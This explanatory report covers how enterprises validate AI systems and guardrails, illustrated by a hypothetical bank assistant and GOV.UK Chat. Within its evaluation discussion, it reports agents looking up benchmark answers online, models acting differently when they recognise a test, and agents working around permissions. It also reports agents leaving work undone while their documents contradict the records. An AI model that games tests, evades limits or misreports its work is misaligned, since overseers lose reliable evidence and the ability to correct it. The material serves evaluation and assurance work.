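# Evidence of robustness and guardrail effectiveness in enterprise AI: evaluation, validation and independent testing

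## What does it mean to say that an AI system has been validated?

An AI system has been validated when someone has judged, based on evidence, that it is fit for a stated use, and has named its limits. Companies make this judgement before they let an AI system deal with customers or staff, and they usually report it in a short evaluation summary, which executives, customers and supervisors read instead of the test results. Validation draws on software testing, statistics and computer security, and developers, vendors and auditors can mean quite different things by "tested", "robust" and "validated".

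A hypothetical bank has built an assistant for its website and app. The assistant answers customers' questions about fees and lost cards, and can block a card or move money between a customer's own accounts. The bank bought the language model from one company and the filters around it from another. Before the launch, its executives receive this summary: "Answer accuracy was 94%. Guardrails blocked 496 of 500 adversarial prompts (99.2%). Independent testing confirmed robustness." Every statement in the summary could be true even if the assistant is unfit to launch.

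### Models, systems and the terms for testing them

A model is the trained network. A system is the model with its prompts, data sources, tools, guardrails and human checks. The deployer is the enterprise that uses the system, whether it built or bought the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the boundary between the two terms ambiguous. They propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, which leaves the system prompt (standing instructions that the deployer writes for the model) and any database the model draws on outside it. Similarly, under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only when it has further components, such as a user interface.

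A model can pass a safety test that the system built on it fails. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first directly and then with five Wikipedia passages that a search had found for each question. Companies often use this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to make a model answer from their own documents. Meta's Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without the passages and 9.2% of the time with them, although about 95% of the sets of passages contained no harmful answer. Models sometimes produced harmful advice from harmless passages. One, for example, used a document about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. Models also sometimes used their own knowledge despite instructions to use only the documents. All eleven models are now old, and one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed close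 to zero with and without the passages, so the size of Llama's increase can't be used to predict how a current product will behave. The experiment does show that a safety score for a model alone can't be used as the score for a system built on it.

Evaluation is any test that measures how a model or system behaves. Validation also judges those measurements against a stated use. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats validation as a kind of evaluation that checks whether a product meets the requirements of its intended use. Verification checks whether the product matches its builders' specification. An assistant can therefore pass verification and still fail validation if the specification left out something customers need. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk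 Management*, which excludes generative AI, similarly describes validation as finding out whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. On NIST's account, validating a system requires knowing its use, its context and the organisation's requirements, so a model developer who knows nothing about a bank can evaluate the model but cannot validate the bank's assistant.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,298 members of the public. Working alone on ten medical scenarios, the language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used any source they liked. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and, as Nature Asia reports, found that users often gave incomplete or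 incorrect information and that the models sometimes misled them. The 94.9% figure correctly measured how the models performed alone, but not how well a service built on them would help the public.

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when inputs, conditions or users differ from what its builders expected, including when someone attacks it. Not everyone includes attacks. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, and covers attacks mainly under security and resilience. A company that calls its assistant robust may therefore have tested it with misspelt questions, hostile ones or both.

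The set of documents given to a model changes between laboratory and deployment. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) varied these documents for five open models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five with no documents and the least safe when one of the documents contained the harmful answer. Documents on the same topic but without the answer had mixed effects. Three models stayed roughly at or below their original rate of harmful answers, a milder result than that of An and colleagues. The loss of safety from retrieval evidently depends on the model, so a deployer has little choice but to test its own combination of model and documents.

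A guardrail is a control around or inside a model that blocks, changes or escalates inputs, outputs or actions that break a policy. The term covers both the refusals that a developer trains into a model and the separate filters that a deployer can add or replace without retraining the model. Many of these filters are also language models and are sensitive to context in the same way. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages attached. Adding these harmless passages reversed the filters' verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those reversals turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A vendor that tests a filter only on bare queries will miss these errors, and a bank may then encounter them when it runs the filter on text with documents attached.

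### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer tells the bank's assistant that someone in Lisbon has stolen her card. She asks it to block the card and move €800 out of her savings so she can pay her hotel.

Her message first reaches an input filter, usually a classifier that labels text as acceptable or not. The filter can stop abuse, plainly criminal requests and familiar attack phrases. It checks only the text, so a thief holding her unlocked phone could get past it by politely asking for the same transfer. It can also block a harmless message, for instance if the words "stolen card" trigger a fraud rule. A guardrail's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of policy-breaking cases it lets through.

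The system then searches the bank's documents and attaches the pages on lost cards and transfers. Retrieval is more a data source than a guardrail, but limits on what it can reach protect customers, because the model cannot quote another customer's records if the search never returns them. These limits don't protect against an out-of-date fee table or instructions that an attacker has planted in a page the search can reach.

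Next, the model reads the message and the pages and decides what to do. It is trained to refuse harmful requests based on their meaning, so it may catch one that the input filter missed. But this training reflects the developer's policies, and the developer doesn't know about the bank's rule that any transfer above €500 needs a second check. The bank can write the rule into the system prompt, which makes the model more likely to follow it but doesn't guarantee that it will.

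To block the card and move the money, the model has to call the bank's other software, and a permission layer can check each call. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes a layer that can allow a call, deny it, alter it or require human approval. Such a layer can enforce the €500 rule whatever the model has written. It cannot stop a harmful sentence that involves no tool, or tell a customer's permitted transfer from an identical one requested by a thief. Strict rules also interfere with legitimate work. In the paper's 225 simulated runs, the strictest settings blocked 68% of the planted violations, but the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 7%. Lists of permitted tools blocked none of the violations; the rules began to block them when they limited what a call could contain and how often a caller could make it. The runs replayed scripted calls without a language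 model, so a bank should not expect the same figures.

An output filter checks a draft reply before the customer sees it. It can catch a leaked account number or investment advice that the bank's policy forbids. It cannot undo a transfer that has already gone through, and a filter that looks for harm but does not check facts will pass a politely worded reply that states the wrong fee. Retrieved text affects output filters too. She et al. found that it changed the filters' verdicts in 8.4% of cases.

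Because €800 is over the limit, the permission layer sends the transfer to a member of staff. Staff can phone the customer, confirm who she is and weigh circumstances the rules don't cover. But they see only the cases an earlier layer sends them, and the more cases they get, the less time they have for each. A request that every layer wrongly passes as harmless never reaches them. Residual risk is the harm that remains possible with all the guardrails in place.

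*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (systems that act through tools), treats the system being tested as a combination of the model, the control software around it and the environment where it works. The same model can carry different risks inside different software. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and a bank that changes a filter or rewrites the system prompt has a new configuration.

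### Who supplies the evidence

No single party can test everything. NIST notes that a model developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how the end user will use it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. The evidence for the bank's assistant comes from five parties.

| Who tests | Document | What it can support | What it leaves to the next party |
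|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | System card | How the model, and sometimes the developer's own product, behaves on general tests | Any particular use, with the deployer's prompts, documents and tools |
| Guardrail vendor | Product sheet | How the filter performs on the vendor's test cases | Performance on the deployer's own traffic and alongside its other layers |
| Deployer's builders | Test log | What the assembled assistant did, case by case | Whether the cases were enough and the failures tolerable |
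| Deployer's validators | Validation report | A judgement of fitness for the stated use | A check by someone with no stake in the launch |
| Outside assessor | Certificate | That a named object met named criteria on a given date | Whatever the criteria omit, and every later change |

A system card or model card describes the developer's own configuration, which does not include the bank's prompts, documents and tools, though the title "system card" can suggest otherwise. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI moved from "model card" to "system card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7, as their products came to include more than a bare model. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though the document also describes product-level safety filtering. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) adds that benchmark scores often fail to predict performance in actual deployments, because safety there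 depends on who is using the system and for what purpose.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 leading AI agents at the end of 2025. Only four had their own system card. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no third-party testing data for 23. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said that developers often "tick the AI safety box" with evidence about the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent itself. A company that buys one of these agents may therefore receive evidence only about the language model and have to produce its own evidence about the rest of the agent.

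The people who build the bank's assistant are the first who can test it as a whole, though they may not do so. Sending questions straight to the model through its API, the interface programmers use, bypasses the bank's app and possibly its filters. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) recommends testing the deployed interface as well as the API, because API tests that score only accuracy don't measure how consistently a system responds, which sources it uses or whether its safety mechanisms work.

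The validators then judge whether the builders' evidence is good enough for the launch. They may belong to a separate team, but their work is still internal validation, because the organisation that wants to launch the assistant employs them. Testing is independent when the tester does not gain from a good result, can choose its methods and can report what it finds. An outside assessor may not meet these conditions, and how informative a certificate is depends on the examination behind it.

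All these documents can go out of date together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a supplier may update its model outside the system owner's control, so that the configuration the owner assured no longer exists. The later documents in the chain also have no settled form yet. NIST's *AI Standards Zero Drafts Pilot Project* has produced a public draft on documenting models and datasets, but its planned standard on testing and validation is still an outline.

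### The bank's three sentences

A reported answer accuracy of 94% is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the testers asked, and whether they took them from real customers or wrote them in the project office. Readers also need to know whether the testers questioned the bare model or the finished assistant, with retrieval and filters switched on. The report should say whether the graders were bank staff or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, and how the testers counted refusals and cases that the assistant handed to staff. The kind of error matters as much as the number, since the six wrong answers in a hundred might be slips about opening hours or wrong overdraft charges.

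The claim "Guardrails blocked 496 of 500 adversarial prompts (99.2%)" includes a total, and the arithmetic is right. Four prompts got through, a miss rate of 0.8%. To interpret that result, a reader also needs to know what the people behind those four prompts obtained, which layer stopped the others, and whether "blocked" means that the assistant refused or that no money moved. It also matters who wrote the prompts and whether the filter's vendor had already trained on them. The prompts could be 500 separate ideas or a few dozen with the wording changed. The testers could have tried each one once or mounted adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. The claim also omits how many ordinary customers the same settings would turn away and how much the rate might change with another 500 prompts.

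"Independent testing confirmed robustness" contains no numbers and leaves out who did the testing, who paid for it and who chose the methods. The executives cannot tell whether the assessors attacked the assistant themselves or read the bank's own results, or whether robustness meant coping with bad spelling, a fraudster or a planted document. They also don't know what result would have led the assessors to withhold their confirmation, whether the assessors found anything that the bank left out of the summary, or whether anyone has changed the model, the filters or the system prompt since the testing ended.

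## How do enterprises test AI systems before using them?

Testing usually starts with a few people typing questions into a prototype and ends when someone senior approves the launch. In between, an enterprise that follows every step builds a set of questions with agreed answers, has experts and LLM judges grade the replies, asks colleagues to attack the system and runs a limited pilot. Many enterprises skip some of these steps, and few publish their results. One of the fuller public accounts comes from the UK's Government Digital Service. Since 2023 it has been developing GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about tax, benefits and visas from published government guidance.

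### From first trials to approval

Public rankings play only a small part in the choice of model. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models. Some used leaderboards to narrow the field, but none ran a full benchmark suite to evaluate a product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless". Twelve began with "vibe checks", typing in prompts and judging the replies by feel. One designer scored each prompt in a huge spreadsheet and still described the method as based on vibes. Teams can learn from these trials what goes wrong and what to test for, but they can't use them to support a figure in an evaluation summary, because nobody fixed the questions or the standard beforehand.

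The trials are more informative when a company tests each model inside the product it plans to use. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models running in commercial agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53 in Codex. Newer models have replaced it, but a company that compares models outside its product could still pick one that does worse with the company's prompts and filters. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team tried several models, including open-source ones, and chose for accuracy within an acceptable waiting time.

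A team also has to decide what counts as a good answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria: answers should stick to the retrieved guidance, address the question, get the facts right, include everything necessary, stay consistent and avoid inappropriate content. The team then needs test questions with answers that experts have agreed in advance. The hypothetical bank might include "What does it cost to withdraw cash abroad?" and take the agreed answer from its current price list. For the customer who wants to move €800 after losing her card, the agreed result is two actions by the assistant, blocking the card and holding the transfer for a member of staff.

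*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that teams in fields as different as human resources and computer infrastructure built their question sets in much the same way. They started with a small "golden" set, collected real user interactions and added to the set after expert review. In regulated fields, where public data is scarce, collecting and labelling the examples could take months. A finished set lets a company compare two versions of a system on the same questions, but it provides no evidence about kinds of question missing from the set.

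Expert grading is slow, so many teams give part of the work to LLM judges, which also make errors. Every team Pan and colleagues interviewed that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. The judge gave each reply a confidence score, and experts checked the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The random sample was needed to find cases where the judge was confident but wrong.

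During a web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. The team used experts and automated tools to measure accuracy, which rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published content, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only questions that it answered, users received accurate answers to about 79% of those in-scope questions.

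In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Staff from across the British government did this to GOV.UK Chat before any member of the public used it, and the AI Security Institute, a government research body, took part in later exercises. Red teaming mainly produces a list of weaknesses to repair. It doesn't show how often failures will occur, because testers choose their attacks rather than behaving like ordinary users. The Government Digital Service acknowledged in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that it could not rule out inappropriate responses. Users of the two later pilots made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving one, and the team reports that its guardrails stopped them all. This is good evidence about casual mischief, but the count can include only attempts that the team recognised, and few pilot users are likely to have had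 a professional attacker's skill or patience.

A pilot tests the system with real users while limiting how many people it can harm. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, then a test with a dozen users, then invitations to 1,000. Later pilots reached 10,136 people on the web and 641 in the GOV.UK app. In the web pilot, some users got no answer because they phrased their questions in ways the assistant could not answer with confidence, a problem that staff-written test questions could easily miss. The team then had the assistant ask clarifying questions. It also ran 99 usability tests with five timed tasks each. Such tests can reveal the kind of failure Bean and colleagues found in their medical experiment, where people using the models did not do well even though the models did well alone.

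Finally, someone with authority reads the evidence and decides whether to use the system. A testing framework for the UK government, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, assigns this "go/no-go" decision to senior responsible owners and governance boards, and allows outside assessors to review the evidence. Approval shows that a named person accepted the remaining risk, but it adds no new evidence about the system. It means more if that person set the pass mark before seeing the results. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service announced that it would open GOV.UK Chat to all users of the app. The announcement gives the 90% accuracy figure but no minimum the assistant had to reach.

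### How common these steps are

Pan and colleagues studied how teams build and test agents, mostly ones already in use. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in full production and six in pilots. They also surveyed practitioners online and received 306 valid responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 of those 86 respondents answered the one about evaluation methods. Of those 31, 74% relied on human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Respondents could name more than one method, and 39% combined an LLM judge with human checking.

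Formal tests were less common. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions of a system to different users and compare the results. Of the five teams with a benchmark, one wrote its own from scratch with expert answers, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

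In the survey, 39% had compared their agent with a non-agent baseline, such as existing software or staff doing the same work, and another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Without a baseline, the bank's executives can't tell from an accuracy of 94% whether the assistant would make more mistakes than the call centre does now.

These percentages are rough. Even a random sample of 31 answers would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. The researchers recruited largely through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and through their own professional networks, and the interviewed teams were concentrated in the Americas. They also sought out teams whose agents had reached users, so companies that tested badly and gave up are largely missing. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners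 work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They did not measure how often the agents failed, so the study can't show whether human checking made the agents safer.

The interviewed teams also put correctness before security. To contain the security risk, they relied on limits to what the agent could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, and three ran them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the live system. One hid its production tools behind a simpler interface. Another gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that agents could get around these when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Survey respondents reported how many steps 60 systems took before a human intervened, and 68% of those systems took at most ten. The researchers finished collecting data in November 2025. Agents can now work alone for much longer, and companies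 may have loosened these limits since.

Younger companies appear to test less. Lu and colleagues surveyed 50 AI product companies affiliated with a start-up accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026, and 27 responded. Seven (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria, and nine relied solely on a small set of hand-inspected sample cases. Only three had structured test sets with automated grading. In 19 companies (70.4%), developers did the testing as a side task. Seventeen (63%) reported low confidence that a new version was better after each model update or prompt change, and two reported none. These 27 start-ups can't represent banks or insurers, though banks and insurers may well buy products from such companies.

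Teams can have low confidence even when they have plenty of data. Van der Maden and colleagues describe teams that collect many results but can't act on them because they can't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the search or the model. If the bank's assistant states the wrong fee, the price list may be out of date, the search may have returned the wrong page, or the model may have misread the right one. Each fault needs a different repair. A score for the final answer doesn't show which fault occurred, but a log of what each layer received and produced usually would.

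Large companies have similar trouble. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of teams at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

Security checks seem to be becoming more common. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of surveyed organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third had no such process. The process might be an attack exercise or a questionnaire that the supplier fills in, and the figures don't separate the two. The figures are consistent with the priorities that Pan and colleagues found, since a company's security department can require a review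 of a product whose builders spent most of their own time on correctness.

### What a buyer can see from outside

A company that buys an AI system seldom sees how the supplier tested it, and suppliers publish little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a Cambridge index of 30 leading agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, found no published internal safety results for 25 agents and no third-party testing data for 23. The researchers could document third-party testing for only three. Only four products had agent-specific system cards, namely ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Products sold to businesses had the largest gaps. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing in 66% of cases for enterprise agents, compared with 44% for chat products.

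These figures measure disclosure, because the researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents. They recorded "None found" when they found no public information and used "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

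A buyer can't tell from public documents whether a supplier has tested thoroughly and kept the results private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers or competitors, or has tested very little. A quarter of the companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed had no explicit criteria to test against. The buyer can ask for the results under a confidentiality agreement. A refusal doesn't show that the product is unsafe, but it leaves the buyer with no evidence from the supplier that the product is safe.

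Some disclosures look more informative than they are. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool that lets companies build their own agents, has compliance certificates and has undergone a penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break into a system. Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test, so buyers can't tell what the testers tried or whether they succeeded. The certificates mostly concern data protection and security controls, and don't show whether an agent built with the tool will give correct answers or carry out the right actions.

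A buyer can also run its own test before live use. *Read and Ignore* (2026) presents one for agents in public services, with fixed rules that a procurement team can apply and document. In the experiments, agents left work undone and wrote documents that contradicted the records they were supposed to use. Agents free to decide what to do tended to read the records and then not act, while agents given instructions tended to act without reading them. *Read and Ignore* recommends testing an agent in the environment where it will work, because good behaviour in a test with plenty of information doesn't show how it will behave with little.

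### When human checking can replace formal tests

Teams that rely on human review and tight limits instead of benchmarks have good reasons. In customer support, human resources and compliance, experts can tell good answers from bad ones where simple rules often can't. A benchmark built for one client may be useless for the next. A reviewer who approves each action also sees real cases, including kinds nobody thought to put in a test set. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues had an agent that diagnosed faults in computer systems and proposed repairs, and an engineer decided whether to carry them out, so a mistake by the agent wasted some of the engineer's time. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement is a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems and that researchers should support it rather than try to replace it.

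A large benchmark might add little safety for a tool like the fault-finding agent, but only if a competent person checks every output before it takes effect and has the time and information to spot an error.

Most customer-facing assistants don't meet that condition. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the app pilot by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states under "human review" that users can see which pages informed an answer and should check them. That helps careful users, but people often ask because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice a mistake. Staff can't realistically check every reply at scale either. If the bank's assistant sent 10,000 replies a day and each took two minutes to check, the bank would need more than 40 full-time checkers.

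A reviewer can also lack the information needed to find an error. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that it has blocked her card when it hasn't. An employee who reads only the conversation sees an apparently correct reply. The failures in *Read and Ignore* were of this kind, and someone had to compare the agent's document with the records to find them. Omitted work is even harder to catch because it may leave nothing to review.

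Human review may even stop once a system is approved for use. The AI Agent Index notes that users closely control enterprise agents while configuring them, but that the finished agents often run without human involvement, triggered by events such as a new email. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A company that accepted limited testing because a person would check everything has to make sure that someone still does.

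Tight limits also have gaps. Read-only access stops an agent from altering records but not from revealing them, and 69% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data. The limits are also software, so they can contain mistakes. The bank's rule that transfers above €500 need a second check might stop one transfer of €800 but allow two of €400 made a minute apart. Testing such a rule is much easier than testing a model's judgement, because the correct result is known in advance and the rule should give it every time.

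Human review can produce evidence as well as prevent harm if the company tracks the results. If staff record how many of the assistant's proposed transfers they reject or correct, and why, the bank gets an error rate from real requests, although it covers only the errors that staff notice. The bank could reasonably rely on this for transfers above €500, where a member of staff sees the account before any money moves. But customers read the assistant's answers about overdraft fees before any staff do, so the bank needs to test those answers with a set of questions and grade the results before launch.

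## Do the tests measure what the summary claims?

Suppose the bank has written its question set and 94% of the assistant's answers pass. Executives who read "Answer accuracy was 94%" will probably think customers can rely on the assistant's answers. The test showed only that a grader accepted 94% of the answers to one list of questions. To judge the gap between the two, a reader has to work back from the claim to the test.

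### From the claim back to the test

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief drawn from the longer paper *Measurement to Meaning*, recommends checking a claim in three steps. The reader first decides whether the claim concerns a criterion, which a test can measure directly (such as accuracy in arithmetic), or a construct, which is abstract (such as intelligence). The reader then writes the claim out in full, and finally asks whether the evidence supports it. For example, a high score in a maths test is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

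Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get about 65% of them right. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences. It gives less support to a claim about specialised science in general, because the benchmark omits fields such as medicine and has no open-ended questions. It gives hardly any support to a claim about graduate-level reasoning. The bank's 94% result also supports some claims better than others. The claim "The assistant matched the agreed answer to 94% of our test questions" needs little more than an accurate record of the test, but "Customers can rely on the assistant" needs evidence on each of the five kinds of validity in the brief.

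Content validity is how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. If most of the bank's test questions are about fees and opening hours, the 94% result is weak evidence that the assistant can handle disputed payments or the account of a customer who has died. The test also checks only the assistant's answers, not its actions, such as whether a card block went through.

A test has criterion validity if its results agree with a standard that people already have reason to trust. The bank may have such a standard if trained reviewers score recordings of its call-centre conversations. They could score a few hundred of the assistant's conversations on the same scoring form. If answers that passed the test often failed the review, the 94% would not measure what the bank normally means by a good answer.

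A test has construct validity if it measures the intended quality rather than something that tends to accompany it. A grader that looks only for the correct percentage will pass an answer that attaches it to the wrong card. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises evaluators to measure the components of a skill separately. For the bank, these might be finding the right page, stating the right fee and mentioning the exceptions. The guide also warns that automated grading draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. A machine can score a fee much more easily than it can score whether an explanation would leave a worried customer with the right idea, so a test may include few questions about explanations.

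External validity is the extent to which a result holds in other settings. The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues showed a failure of external validity. The bank's 94% result may not hold for a customer who types "card gone what now" on a phone, or after the bank changes its price list.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score. If the bank closes its phone line for fee questions because of the 94%, customers who get a wrong answer have nowhere to check it. Those customers may be concentrated in one group, such as people writing in a second language, which an average hides. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil-rights organisation, tested whether language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed,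 argues that current benchmarks were not designed to detect this kind of discrimination and asks for separate results for each legally protected group.

### Why logs and incident counts are not evaluations

A bank running a pilot can also cite figures from its own records. It might report that the assistant drew only 12 complaints about wrong fees in three months. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such records are often used to support claims they weren't designed to support.

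Lin and colleagues use automated driving as their case study. California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, when automated driving was switched off or a human took over. A company that tests on quiet roads may report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre, regardless of which has the better software, and the state's motor vehicle department does not present the reports as a comparison between companies. In national crash data, several reports may describe one crash, some information is unverified, and the counts are not adjusted for distance driven. Lin and colleagues regard a study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo vehicles as stronger evidence, because it related crashes to mileage and compared them with those of human drivers. The study's conclusion holds only for similar roads and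 conditions.

The missing information could reverse a conclusion drawn from the bank's complaints. Suppose the call centre drew five complaints about wrong fees in the same three months that the assistant drew 12. The assistant looks worse, but if it answered 40,000 fee questions and the call centre 5,000, it drew three complaints per 10,000 questions and the call centre drew ten. Even then, the assistant may not be more accurate, because the call centre may get harder questions, and a customer who reads a wrong fee in an app may never notice it.

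Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before interpreting such data. The contract states the assumptions that connect the records to the claim and guards against five mismatches.

| Mismatch | What the contract has to state | How the bank could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability being judged, and why the recorded event measures it | Complaints reflect annoyance as well as wrong answers |
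| Exposure | How many opportunities the event had to occur | Twelve complaints could come from 400 questions or 40,000 |
| Domain | The users and conditions that the claim covers | Pilot users volunteered, and may be more at ease with apps |
| Capture | How staff record and classify events | The call centre files fee complaints under another heading |
| Governance | Who controls the data, chose the comparison and can check the analysis | The project team picks the call centre's worst quarter as the baseline |

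One log entry showing that €800 left an account without the second check is enough to prove that the rule failed at least once, and the bank can fix the rule without knowing how many transfers there were. To claim that such failures are rare, or rarer than under the old system, the bank needs the number of transfers and some assurance that the log would have recorded any other failures. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* illustrates its argument with only one industry and leaves open how well the contract would transfer to others, but a failure count without a total is as hard to interpret for bank transfers as it is for driving.

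Giving two systems the same test does not by itself make their scores comparable. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, the bank might compare two assistants on single questions and grade only the first reply. When a question is vague, one assistant guesses and the other asks which card the customer means. The second would lose marks for asking, even though clarifying questions helped users of GOV.UK Chat.

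### When the system knows the test

If test questions were included in a model's training data, the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. This is called contamination, and it can raise the model's score without making it more useful. The usual protection is to keep the questions or answers private. A recent NIST testing programme does this to prevent models from being exposed to the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

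Agents with internet access can also find the answers during the test. NIST evaluators reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges taken from past competitions. They found that agents searched the web for published walkthroughs and sometimes retrieved the exact secret string required as the answer, which automatic scoring would have recorded as a solved challenge.

The bank wrote its questions privately, so the model's developer has probably never seen them. The bank's own builders are more likely to distort the score. If they run the same 300 questions every week, rewrite the system prompt whenever one fails and report the last score, the 94% partly measures how well they have fitted the prompt to those questions. Testing once before launch on a second set that the builders never see avoids this.

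The model may also have memorised the bank's public price list from the web. If so, the assistant can give correct fees without reading the bank's documents, but only until the fees change. Testers can check for this by changing a fee in a test copy of the price list and seeing which figure the assistant gives.

New questions don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Test prompts often have features that real messages lack, such as invented names, tidy wording or a balance of exactly €1,000. A model that has learnt to associate these features with tests may refuse a request that it would carry out for a customer, or carry out a check that it would otherwise skip. This can make the score wrong even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Safety tests are probably more exposed to this problem than factual ones, because a model that recognises a test may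 infer that the testers want a refusal, but it can't infer a fact such as the overdraft fee.

The international network's guide recommends that prompts, style of interaction and difficulty resemble real use, which also makes a test harder to recognise. The bank could start from real customer messages and change the personal details. It could also give the assistant two versions of the same risky request, one obviously artificial and one taken from pilot traffic, and compare the assistant's behaviour. A large difference would cast doubt on every safety score from artificial prompts. Similar behaviour would be reassuring, but only about the features the testers varied.

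### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

If an LLM judge graded the bank's answers, 94% is the share that the judge accepted, which may include some wrong answers and exclude some correct ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

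The accepted answers consist of correct ones that the judge rightly passed and wrong ones that it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.60, so it rejects 1% of correct answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones. The true accuracy is then (0.94 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.54 / 0.59, which is 91.5%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 915 are correct and 85 are wrong. The judge accepts 906 of the correct answers and 34 of the wrong ones, for a total of 940. The correction lowers the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, but it raises the share of wrong answers from 6% to 8.5%, an increase of about 40%.

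Judge errors can also make a system look worse than it is. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the same 94% would mean a true accuracy of 98.9%, because most of the rejected answers would be correct. A reader who knows only that the bank used an LLM judge can't tell whether the 94% is too high or too low.

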